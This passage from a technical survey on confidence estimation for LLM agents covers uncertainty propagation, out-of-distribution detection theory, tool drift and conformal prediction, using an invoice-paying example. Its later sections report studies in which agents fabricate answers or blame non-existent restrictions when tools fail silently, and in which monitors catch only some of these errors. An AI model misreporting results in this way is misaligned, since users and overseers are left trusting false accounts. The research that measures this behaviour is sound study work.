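The first repair adds the uncertainty that a step inherits from earlier ones. Suppose an agent chooses at random between two supplier records and then always pays the account it finds. Once it has opened a record, the payment step has an entropy of zero. Across all the runs that could have happened, the choice of account has an entropy of 0.693 nats, all of it from the earlier choice. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, write the total for decision $y_t$ on task $x$ as

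$$H(y_t \mid x) = H(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, x) + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} I(y_t; y_i \mid y_{i+1:t-1}, x)$$

The first term is the uncertainty that remains once the earlier decisions are known, and the mutual-information terms are the uncertainty inherited from those decisions. Computing them exactly would require exploring every branch of the task. Duan and colleagues instead sample ten runs, with ten candidate decisions at each step, and estimate the inherited uncertainty from how much the candidates at earlier steps differ. If the candidates at an earlier step all agree, that step passes on almost no uncertainty.

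*TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is designed to detect rare critical episodes, which an average can hide. For example, nine steps with a risk of 0.1 and one with a risk of 2 have an average risk of 0.29, lower than that of ten steps at 0.3. Each step's score is the largest of four weighted signals: surprising words, repetition, a mismatch in meaning between a tool call and its result, and a mismatch between the agent's message and the user's reply. The task's score combines the score of the worst step with the average of the worst few.

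In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) adapted scores designed for single answers to work across multiple turns. To compute the scores, they combined token probabilities across turns in several ways, asked the model to judge its own log, or ran the task three more times and compared the runs. They also adapted SAUP, an earlier method that gives more weight to uncertainty in critical situations. They tested five models on τ²-bench and on the multi-turn tasks of BFCL-v4, a later version of the function-calling benchmark that Ye and colleagues used.

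The table shows how much each approach changed AUROC.

| Source | Method | Benchmark | AUROC | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Inherited uncertainty | AgentBench-OS (Linux tasks), average of five models | 0.771 | 0.748 for averaged entropy | +0.023 |
| Duan and colleagues | Inherited uncertainty | StrategyQA (questions with Wikipedia search), average of five models | 0.628 | 0.593 for averaged entropy | +0.035 |
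| Tayebati and colleagues | Critical episodes | τ²-bench, three models in three domains | 0.673 to 0.809 | Best of four existing scores in each case | +0.040 to +0.201 |
| Bouchard and Chauhan | Agreement in actions between runs | BFCL-v4 and τ²-bench, average | 0.705 | 0.628 for token probabilities | +0.077 |
| Bouchard and Chauhan | Adaptation of SAUP | τ²-bench, average | 0.434 | 0.53 for the last turn's token probability | −0.10 |

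The gains from inherited uncertainty are small but fairly consistent. The method beat its best rival in eight of ten combinations of model and benchmark, twice by only 0.002. It needs about 100 sampled decisions per step, although the rival scores used the same samples. It also assumes that the agent's decisions fully determine what the tools return, which sets the missing tool-output term to zero.

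The search for critical episodes brought the largest gains, averaging 0.11 across the nine cases. The 37.1% improvement that Tayebati and colleagues report is relative, from 0.541 to 0.742. In all nine cases, taking the largest signal at each step also beat adding the signals, by 0.004 to 0.105. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on telecom tasks, the score crossed its alarm threshold within the first fifth of the task in 97.4% of failed runs. That percentage covers only failures, so it doesn't show how often the alarm would interrupt a successful run.

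However, scoring a run by its worst moment isn't reliable with every signal. When Bouchard and Chauhan scored GPT-4o-mini's runs by the turn with the lowest average token probability, AUROC was 0.72 on retail tasks and 0.24 on telecom tasks. The critical-episode score may therefore succeed more because it has signals for loops and mismatches, or because its weights were tuned on held-out τ²-bench tasks, than because it takes a maximum. Its signals suit conversations that visibly break down, but a payment to an altered account involves no loop, and the record matches the request that retrieved it. The surprise signal also excludes purely numeric tokens, so a changed account number can't raise it.

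Token probabilities were the least dependable of the adapted scores. Of 240 combinations of score, model and benchmark, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5. On telecom tasks with Qwen3.5-9B, the same probability score had an AUROC of 0.725 when averaged over all turns but 0.228 when taken from the first turn alone. Asking the model for the probability that its run had succeeded worked well on BFCL-v4, where the AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.85, but less well on airline tasks, where it ranged from 0.23 to 0.66.

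Agreement between repeated runs did best on average. The averages in the table use the best variant for each model and benchmark, chosen after seeing the results, so a designer who had to pick one in advance should expect worse results. The confidence intervals are also wide, typically about ±0.10. The most informative failure came from a variant that used a second model to judge whether two runs had reached the same outcome. Its AUROC was as high as 0.868 on airline tasks with Qwen3.5-9B but fell to 0.342 on telecom tasks with GPT-4o-mini, which solved only 11% of them. Most comparisons there were between two failed runs, and when failed runs end the same way, this variant gives them high confidence scores.

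Bouchard and Chauhan computed all their scores after the task had ended, so their experiments don't show whether acting on a score during a task would prevent failures. The best-performing family of scores also compares repeated runs, and the company can't pay an invoice four times to see whether the runs agree. It would have to rehearse the payment on a copy of its mailbox and supplier database, and the copy would contain the same altered record.

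## Can any method recognise inputs unlike its training data?

The scores discussed so far measure how firmly one or more models settle on an answer or an action. Out-of-distribution detection instead scores the input by how much it resembles the training data. The company that pays invoices might run such a detector on every supplier record and hold the invoice whenever the record looks unlike the training data.

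### Three ways to measure novelty

A density detector uses a generative model to learn the probability distribution of the training data, then flags inputs to which the model gives a low probability. The surprise scores for tool outputs in the previous section work this way. The method assumes that the model will give a low probability to inputs unlike the training data.

A distance detector works inside a trained network, which turns each input into a list of numbers $z$ called features. If $\mu$ is the average of the training features and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary, the usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

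$$(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

A feature value 3 away from the average counts as 9 if the feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 0.09 if it is 10. Jin and colleagues' error bound $\Gamma$ has a similar form, so this distance is a natural candidate for a pessimistic agent to use. Using it relies on the assumption that the network's features reflect whatever makes an input unlike the training data.

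The third option is a classifier trained on both familiar and unusual examples. This approach relies on future unusual inputs resembling those in the training set.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, compared versions of all three methods on text. They trained one model to summarise BBC news and another to translate between English and French, then tested both with texts from other sources as well. Their probability score was the perplexity of the model's own output. Their distance score was the distance to the training texts minus the distance to general web text, and their classifier learned to tell the training texts from the same web text. The table gives the AUROC for separating texts from other sources from those resembling the training data.

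| Foreign texts | Perplexity of the output | Distance of the input | Classifier on the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| News from CNN and the Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.828 | 0.997 |
| News from 38 publishers | 0.665 | 0.930 | 0.959 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.851 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Legal texts (translation) | 0.392 | 0.389 | 0.485 |
| Subtitles (translation) | 0.359 | 0.969 | 0.950 |

Perplexity was worse than chance on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, because the model's summaries of them tended to have lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles. Yet a common failure was to summarise a CNN article as a notice that all images are copyrighted. Distance and the classifier did well on most sources, but no method recognised the legal texts as unlike the training data. Those texts shared more of their individual words with the training data than any other outside source did.

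### Why foreign data can look more probable

Density detectors can also fail when the model scores the input itself. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained an image model called Glow on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The model needed an average of 3.46 bits per colour value to encode new photographs of the same kind, but only 2.39 bits for photographs of house numbers, which were not in its training data. With 3,072 values per image, the average gap corresponds to a probability density about $2^{3300}$ times higher for the house numbers. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to animals and vehicles than to house numbers.

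Nalisnick and colleagues explained the gap by the mean and spread of the pixel values and the shape of the learned density. Unfamiliar images whose pixel values vary less can get high density because they fall near the centre of the distribution. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found more generally that simpler images get higher likelihoods, and improved detection by correcting for complexity. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) instead attributed the problem to background patterns that familiar and unfamiliar inputs share, and cancelled their effect by comparing the model's likelihoods with those of a second model trained on perturbed inputs.

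Flagging improbable inputs can also fail when the model is perfect, because, as *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) points out, the most probable input need not be a typical one. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of holding each invoice, independently of the others, and pays the rest. The most probable log of 100 decisions contains no holds, and is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular log with ten holds. But there are 17 trillion different logs with ten holds, so ten holds occur 13% of the time, and no holds only about once in 38,000 logs. A detector that flags improbable logs would rate the log without holds as the most normal, although it suggests that the agent has stopped checking. The paper's method therefore flags inputs with unusually high or unusually low probability, but the paper reports that success on the same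 pair of datasets varies drastically between models.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) uses a related idea to explain why image models never generate the foreign images to which they assign such high likelihoods. Probability is density multiplied by volume, so a very thin region can have a high density and almost no probability. Suppose a model gives 0.1% of its probability to a region that is 10,000 times thinner in one direction than the region for familiar data. The density there is about ten times higher, yet only one generated sample in 1,000 comes from it. The paper's detector accepts an input only if its density is high and the region around it isn't thin, and it matched or beat the best results for the same kinds of model. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC below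 0.1 for house numbers without correction. Reversing the score would detect them very well, but it would fail on foreign data that really are less probable.

Li and colleagues argue that such repairs miss a more basic problem. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input $x$ is foreign are

$$\frac{P(\text{foreign}\mid x)}{P(\text{familiar}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid \text{foreign})}{p(x\mid \text{familiar})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{foreign})}{P(\text{familiar})}$$

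A more accurate density model of familiar data can be worse at detecting foreign inputs, because it estimates only $p(x\mid\text{familiar})$. In one example, familiar values follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and foreign values one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A density model that is exactly right about the familiar values detects foreign ones with an AUROC of 0.86. A model that wrongly puts the familiar centre far below zero reaches 0.92, the best possible, because it treats larger values as less probable.

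### What features and examples leave out

Distance detectors rely on the features a network learned in training, which may not distinguish new inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then measured how well feature distance separated these from images of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance, because training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats.

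To test whether a better distance measure could solve the problem, they also trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images, which gave it information a real detector wouldn't have. Its AUROC on a difficult set of foreign images still stayed below 0.95 for the largest network they tried, which had learned from internet-scale data. Using only the most informative features improved the distance score by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best features for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others.

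A classifier trained with examples of unusual inputs can also miss inputs that don't resemble those examples. Li and colleagues trained one to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble those examples, but did not reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar classes.

Outlier exposure also uses unusual examples, training a network to give all its labels equal probability on them. This improved detection of most new kinds of object but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar objects. An agent that pays invoices, if trained this way, might recognise more foreign records but also become unsure about a genuine invoice with a new layout.

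### When detection is learnable

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied mathematically whether any algorithm could avoid these failures. The algorithm is trained only on familiar data. Detection is learnable if, as the amount of this data grows, the algorithm's error approaches the lowest error that any rule available to it could achieve. This must hold for every combination of familiar and foreign data under consideration, and for any share of foreign inputs.

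Their first negative result concerns overlap, where the same input could come from either source. Detection is then unlearnable if the available rules include one that is right about all familiar inputs and one that is right about all foreign inputs. "Accept everything" and "reject everything" meet this condition. Suppose altered supplier records have exactly the same text as genuine ones. If 1% of records are altered, accepting them all gives the lowest error, and if 99% are altered, rejecting them all does. An algorithm trained only on genuine records can't learn what share is altered, so it can't determine which rule is better.

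The journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), extends the results to AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of foreign inputs. Overlap can still make detection unlearnable, because two possible foreign sources may overlap with different parts of the familiar data. The best ranking of inputs then differs between the sources, and a detector can't learn from the training data which source will appear.

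Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and foreign data don't overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for rules of limited flexibility when there are infinitely many possible inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that removing the limit on flexibility doesn't help. Infinitely many boundaries fit any finite set of familiar examples, so a new input between two known examples could be familiar or foreign.

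The positive results require extra assumptions. When familiar and foreign inputs do not overlap, detection is learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite and the rules are flexible enough. It is also learnable if a minimum distance separates foreign inputs from familiar ones. If the range of inputs is also bounded, a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training examples works. Garov and Chaudhuri add that smooth probability densities can replace the minimum distance. Fang and colleagues show that, if there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions, detection is learnable exactly when a single rule can be nearly optimal for the familiar data and for every foreign source that might accompany them.

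Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well on benchmarks because the data there have such convenient properties, which an agent's inputs may lack. The number of possible 100-token texts from a vocabulary of 100,000 is $10^{500}$, which is finite but far larger than any training set. A record in an unknown format may be very different from familiar ones, but an altered account number may differ from the genuine one in a single digit. Fang and colleagues conclude that no detector will work everywhere and that different situations need different algorithms.

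### New consequences in ordinary words

It is hard to say which inputs are familiar to a language-model agent. A distance detector needs the features of the training data, but these data are vast and mostly undisclosed. A company can use its own past logs instead, but the detector then tests whether a record is new to the company rather than to the model. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes detection by distance between embeddings, and by the ratio of the probabilities that a model gives a text before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). This ratio measures resemblance to the fine-tuning data, which the company has, but not to everything the model was trained on earlier.

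Familiar text can also describe an unfamiliar system. Suppose the company installs a new payment tool with a "test" flag. According to the tool's description, setting the flag makes the tool check the account details without moving any money. The agent has doubts about an account, so it sends a test payment of 86,400. But the flag has no effect, and the money leaves the bank.

The text is ordinary because test modes are common and the description uses standard wording. The agent would have read the same description and written the same call if the flag had worked. Any score computed from that text therefore has the same value in both cases, and its AUROC for telling working flags from broken ones is exactly 0.5. This is the case of complete overlap in Fang and colleagues' theory. The two cases differ in what the call does to outside systems, which the agent sees only in part. Even afterwards,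 the tool may return "accepted" in both cases, and only the bank balance shows that the payment was real.

To decide whether to use the flag, the agent needs to know how often such flags fail, but a novelty detector does not estimate that rate. It might also mark a working tool as unfamiliar because the developer gave its test mode an odd name.

### Does broad pretraining leave much that is new?

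Large language models may be less prone to these errors than the narrowly trained models in the examples with cats, dogs and house numbers. They have been trained on descriptions of so many tools that few may be wholly new to them, and they may handle a new one by analogy. Li and colleagues agree that broad pretraining generally improves detection, although it doesn't remove the errors. Tests on unfamiliar tools and environments in 2026 only partly support the argument from broad training.

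*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) evaluated a trained critic, which checks an agent's tool calls, on tool descriptions from outside its main benchmark. The agent completed only about 2% of these tasks, with or without such safeguards. The critic was designed to catch wrong tools and arguments that the request didn't support, but only 27% of the failed runs contained either error. Most failures came from broader weaknesses, such as malformed calls and calls to tools that didn't exist. The tasks were also much harder than those in the main benchmark, averaging 12.4 turns, so novelty alone doesn't explain the low success rate. A detector that flagged every unfamiliar description would seem accurate here because nearly every task failed, but with a more capable agent, most of the same warnings might be false alarms.

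Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, kept the goal of a terminal task the same but broke an assumption behind a successful approach, such as where a resource is or how a tool behaves. Agents did substantially worse on the changed tasks. They often came across evidence of the change but failed to work out its cause and revise their plan. Training on such changes improved performance on changes held out of training.

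Detectors trained on agents' logs also transfer unevenly. *TrajAD* (2026) trained a detector to find errors in logs from mathematics, reasoning, coding and web tasks, then tested it on tasks in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated environment. Its macro-F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the classes, improved from 70.9% to 83.1%, which suggests that different domains share some signs of error. However, *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that trained detectors lost their advantage over a simpler detector that used no tool features once about half the tools were new.

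Broad pretraining also has a drawback for novelty detection. If it makes nearly every tool description look familiar, a detector will rarely flag one, even when the tool itself behaves in an unfamiliar way. An agent may therefore get better at using new tools while unfamiliar descriptions become a less useful warning sign.

### Strange text and unreliable predictions

A pessimistic agent needs a bound on its prediction error, so detecting unfamiliar text helps only to the extent that unfamiliarity predicts error. Ren and colleagues measured this relation using people's ratings of the summaries. Among articles from the BBC, the familiar source, the rank correlation between familiarity and quality was only 0.02 using the input's distance and 0.05 using the output's. Perplexity did better, at 0.26, but fell to 0.07 on casual dialogues. When the researchers pooled all the sources, the output's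 distance reached 0.39 and perplexity 0.30, and combining perplexity with both distances gave 0.42. Distance helped identify the sources on which the model did badly, while perplexity helped identify the weaker summaries within the familiar source.

Inputs from outside the training data can be harmless. The translation model was not trained on the legal texts, but it translated them better than texts from any other source outside its training set. A perfect novelty detector would have blocked these translations, which were among the model's best.

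Familiar text can also lead to unreliable predictions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates, although the question is ordinary. Birthdays, like supplier account numbers, follow no pattern from which a model could work out one it hasn't memorised. According to their analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong immediately after pretraining.

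Semantic entropy would be high for the three birthday answers because they disagree, but a novelty detector that scored the question would be unlikely to flag it. Both methods can miss the broken test flag, because its description is ordinary and the sampled answers may all say that no money will move.

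## What happens to confidence estimates when tools change?

A company can test an agent's confidence estimates on its own tools, but those tools may later change. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to other programs. They tested 1,869 remotely hosted MCP servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. The version histories of 515 servers showed that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools by the latest version and withdrawn another 22.1%.

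### Five kinds of drift

Drift is change over time in what tools return or in what their outputs mean. It can start with a changed interface. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, a train-ticket tool accepted either a city or a station code, and an update added a note about where to look up the codes. Before the update, the agent asked for all morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. Afterwards, it looked up the codes for two stations and asked only about trains between them. Every call was valid, but the agent's score fell from 10 to 5 out of 10.

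Data can also go stale. Suppose the agent that pays invoices reads a copy of the supplier database that a program refreshes every night. If the program stops running, a supplier that changed banks on Tuesday still has its old account number in the copy on Friday. Sometimes the meaning of a field changes while its format stays the same, as when the 2% early-payment discount switched from being recorded as 2 to 0.02.

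In a silent failure, a tool reports success but returns nothing or only part of the data. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes an agent that received half the rows of a sales file and reported total revenue of 32,000, when the correct total was 48,750.

Finally, the agent's own actions can change what its tools return. When the agent delays paying an unclear invoice, the supplier may resend it under a new number. The clerks paid on time, so their archive contains few such duplicates. The more cautious the agent is, the more often it will find two invoices for the same debt.

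### Thresholds fitted on old runs

An agent needs a threshold to turn a confidence score into a decision, and designers usually fit it on past runs. Suppose the agent stated 97% confidence for most past payments, and 99% of those payments were right. Recalibrating on those runs turns 97% into 99%, which is above the 93.6% threshold for paying. If the nightly refresh stops and 10% of the account numbers go out of date, only about $0.9 \times 0.99 \approx 89\%$ of such payments will be right, so the agent should hold these invoices. But the records look the same as before, so it still states 97%, converts this to 99% and pays.

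A harmless tool update can make an agent hold payments unnecessarily. Suppose the agent scores each payment call by summing the negative log-probabilities of its tokens, and holds any payment that scores above 0.4. A typical call scores 0.1. An update then adds two comment fields, and the agent fills each with a single token that it gave a probability of 0.8. This adds $-2\ln 0.8 \approx 0.45$ to every score, so a typical call now scores about 0.55. The agent now holds every payment, although the accounts and amounts are as reliable as before.

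In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) measured how far thresholds miss their targets when the calibration data differ from the test data. For each of 19 uncertainty estimates, they used 500 calibration questions to find thresholds that would catch a chosen share of wrong answers. They then measured the share each threshold caught on 1,000 trivia questions, and averaged the gap between the chosen and actual shares over all targets from 0% to 100%. The table gives this average gap in percentage points for three of the estimates. "Self-check" asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability it gives to "true".

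| | Calibrated on the same trivia set | Calibrated on another factual set | Calibrated on school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, self-check | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, verbalized confidence | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, semantic entropy | 6.0 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, self-check | 12.3 | 16.3 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, verbalized confidence | 8.4 | 13.1 | 14.2 |

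Semantic entropy was one of only four estimates whose gap stayed below 10 points in every case. Verbalized confidence missed by 17 points for Llama even when the calibration questions came from the same set. This is probably because the model outputs only a few different numbers, and no threshold can separate answers with the same number.

Bakman and colleagues also altered the questions. Adding earlier chat messages or typing errors made little difference to most estimates. Telling the model to answer confidently and without hesitation harmed the estimates more, particularly GPT-4o-mini's token-probability scores, but had less effect on estimates that compare sampled answers. None of these changes affected the right answer, and the models used no tools. The results therefore don't show that semantic entropy is robust to stale data, which all ten samples may copy.

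### Conformal prediction and exchangeability

Conformal prediction sets a threshold that comes with a guarantee. It turns scores into sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate, as Gibbs and Candès (2021) explain in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Suppose the company has 99 past invoices with known correct accounts and accepts an error rate $\alpha$ of 10%. Let the score $S(x,y)$ be 1 minus the probability that the model gives to account $y$ for invoice $x$. The company sorts the 99 scores of the correct accounts and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$. For a new invoice, the set contains every account that scores no higher:

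$$C(x) = \{\,y : S(x,y) \le \hat q\,\}$$

If $\hat q$ is 0.3, for example, the set contains any account to which the model gives a probability of at least 70%.

The guarantee requires the old and new invoices to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new invoice's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct account. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated. But the 90% is an average over all invoices. If a tenth of them name a lender as payee, the sets could include the correct account for every other invoice and miss it for all of these.

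The steps of an agent's task aren't exchangeable, meaning that their order matters. An agent chooses to open a supplier's record, and what it reads there determines what it does next. Treating each whole task as one case avoids this problem, but only while the tasks and tools stay the same. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists further reasons why exchangeability is hard to justify in deployed systems, including model updates and users who adapt to earlier responses. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models after changing their sampling temperature or numerical precision. Tests that kept the calibration settings substantially overstated the models' reliability under other settings.

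*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) gives an extreme example. Language models classified network traffic and then identified the type of attack, producing a set of possible labels at each step. The target was for both sets to contain the right label 90% of the time. When the calibration and test data came from the same source, they did so 92.7% of the time on average. Li then applied classifiers trained and calibrated on one dataset to traffic from another. The sets missed the right label every time in all 12 tests, although the most likely label was still right in up to 78% of cases.

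Between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty, which explains how a classifier could choose well and still fail completely. If the threshold requires a probability of 70% and the right account gets 60%, the set leaves that account out even if it is the model's first choice. An empty set works as a warning because the company can see it without knowing the right answer. But if the model copies an outdated account number and assigns it a 99% probability, the set contains only that account and the company gets no warning.

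### Updating the threshold after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès adapt the method to changing conditions by adjusting the error level after each prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\alpha_t$ is the level used for prediction $t$, and $\gamma$ is the step size. The error $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, one miss lowers the level from 0.1 to $0.1 + 0.05 \times (0.1 - 1) = 0.055$, so the next set is larger or the same size. Each success raises the level by 0.005, so nine successes make up for one miss.

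Over $T$ predictions, the observed error rate differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma} = \frac{0.9+0.05}{0.05\,T} = \frac{19}{T}$$

This guarantee holds however the tools change. After 1,000 predictions, the error rate must lie between 8.1% and 11.9%. After 100, it could still be as high as 29%, and after 20 the bound is too loose to be useful. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the original because it covers only the average over the whole sequence.

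The average can also hide useless sets. Three misses in a row take the level from 0.1 to −0.035, and at any level below zero the set contains every possible account. Such a set can't miss, so it counts as a success, and after eight of them the level is positive again. If a tool has changed so much that any smaller set misses the right account, the method will still reach its 10% target by producing, on average, nine sets that contain every account for each one that misses.

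Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily forecasts of how much stock prices would vary. The adaptive intervals contained the outcome close to 90% of the time over two-year periods. With fixed-level intervals, that share strayed far from 90%, as it did for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The four stocks they show were chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all 12 they examined. Stock forecasts suit the method because the outcome is known the next day.

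A company may not learn for weeks that it has paid the wrong account. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyses such delays. If each outcome arrives $\tau$ predictions late, the method splits into $\tau$ separate sequences, each learning from one outcome in every $\tau$. A company that makes 50 payments a day and hears about errors after 20 days has a $\tau$ of 1,000. The bound becomes $19{,}000/T$, so the company would need a million payments, or about 55 years, to guarantee being within 1.9 points of its target. El Halabi and Brandt argue that the delay should be compared with how long past errors remain informative. In their simulations, this ratio explained performance well for one kind of process and less well for two others.

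Some errors go undetected. If the agent misreads a discount and pays too much, the supplier may not complain. The company then records a success, and the level rises by 0.005. Twenty such errors would raise the level from 0.1 to 0.2, so the agent would become less cautious because of its mistakes.

Even immediate and complete feedback comes after the action, so the first payment after the tool changes still uses the level fitted to the old tool. If that payment of 86,400 goes to an account that no longer belongs to the supplier, lowering the level to 0.055 can help only with later invoices.

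### Failures reported as successes

In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) tested what agents tell users when a tool fails silently. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3) answered 30 routine requests using 12 simulated business tools, such as a customer database and a transaction ledger. Each tool reported success but returned an empty list, a null value, an unexplained error code, or a record containing only an identifier. After excluding runs that ended in technical errors, Singh had 396 responses.

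Another language model classified 56.6% of the responses as fabrications and 43.2% as honest reports of a technical problem. The fabrication rate ranged from 50% to 75% across the four models. However, "fabrication" included telling a user that no profile was available for the requested ID. That is a natural reading of an empty list, which many databases return when a person isn't on file. The 56.6% is therefore a better measure of how often agents accept a silent failure as fact than of how often they invent data. Accepting a silent failure can still do harm, since an agent may pay an invoice twice if a failed search returns no earlier payment.

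One of the 396 responses blamed a restriction that didn't exist. When Singh added an instruction to prioritise privacy and data security, 15 of 380 responses blamed such a restriction, nine of them about medical records. Someone reading such a refusal would look for a policy instead of a broken tool.

Kaynar and colleagues compared the agents' answers with known correct ones, so their measure of fabrication is stricter. Four agents attempted 30 tasks with real files and databases while the researchers introduced faults. When a tool returned plausible but incomplete data, 38.3% of runs ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. When the operating system denied access to a file, 15.3% of runs ended that way and 78.1% ended with an honest report of failure. A separate experiment introduced the fault at the same point each time and changed only what the tool returned. Incomplete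 data led to fabrication in 35.2% of runs, compared with 16.0% for an explicit denial.

The agents rarely checked further. In 91% of the runs with incomplete or malformed data, they repeated the faulty call at most once. Telling them never to fabricate didn't help with incomplete data (the rate went from 38% to 40%), since an agent that hasn't detected missing rows can't apply the instruction to them.

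The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from reasoning in writing before they acted, fabrication on incomplete data rose from 38% to 52%. But Kraishan found that models trained to reason at length had a fault detection rate 9.3 percentage points lower than ordinary models from the same families. The two results are compatible because the first compares the same models with and without written reasoning, while the second compares differently trained models.

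### Benchmarks with changing tools

Liu and colleagues tested 12 models on 201 tasks while a language model repeatedly updated the tools as a developer might. A judge model rated each agent's task completion from 1 to 10. After five rounds of updates, GPT-5.4's average had fallen from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell less, from 7.15 to 6.77. For these three models, planning and reasoning errors each rose by about 35%, but calls that broke the tools' format rules did not increase significantly. Most of the added errors were therefore of a kind that may not produce an error message.

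The agents read the current tool descriptions at the start of each run, so outdated memories can't explain the decline. Updates also don't always make tools harder to use. On real servers, GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with current versions and 6.63 with older ones, although the tasks may have suited the current versions better.

*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) tested how a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, handled renamed parameters, outdated examples in tool descriptions and similar-looking tools. Of the 67 calls that were right before these changes and wrong afterwards, 65 were invalid or incomplete. A simple program could therefore catch these errors by checking each call against the tool's current definition. Showing the model what was wrong raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3% on one benchmark and from 58.0% to 80.5% on another. But the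 researchers never changed what the tools did, and a format check can't detect a valid call whose effect has changed.

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an agent's stored instructions for calling a tool become invalid when the tool's interface changes. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) lists adaptation to such changes as untested. An agent that keeps notes between tasks could be most confident about the tools it has used most, because its notes contain many successes with their old versions.

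None of these tests measured confidence. Liu and colleagues rated task completion and planning, Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured accuracy, and Kraishan recorded whether agents remarked on a fault. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) describes other benchmarks that add, rename and withdraw tools, but they also measure task success. Xuan and colleagues did measure confidence when they replaced a fixed copy of Wikipedia with live web search, but live search made the questions easier. To find out whether confidence falls when a change makes an agent fail more often, researchers could run the same tasks before and after an update and compare the change in confidence with the change in success.

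### When drift is visible in the outputs

A renamed parameter usually produces an error message, which Kraishan's agents rarely overlooked. Without an error message, an agent can notice drift only if something else it reads contradicts the faulty output. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that later tool calls may reveal the contradiction in time, after the error has influenced the agent, or never. For example, the paying agent might find the right account number on a purchase order before it pays, or learn of the mistake afterwards from the supplier's complaint.

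Checking an answer against the tool outputs may not catch an error if the outputs are incomplete. If an agent receives only half the rows, their sum will match the tool output but still be the wrong total. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that made this check and also used a stronger model to watch for mistakes. It reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% across all faults, but on incomplete data the rate was still 32.1%, down from 38.3%. The monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with incomplete data, because it started supervising only after an error appeared.

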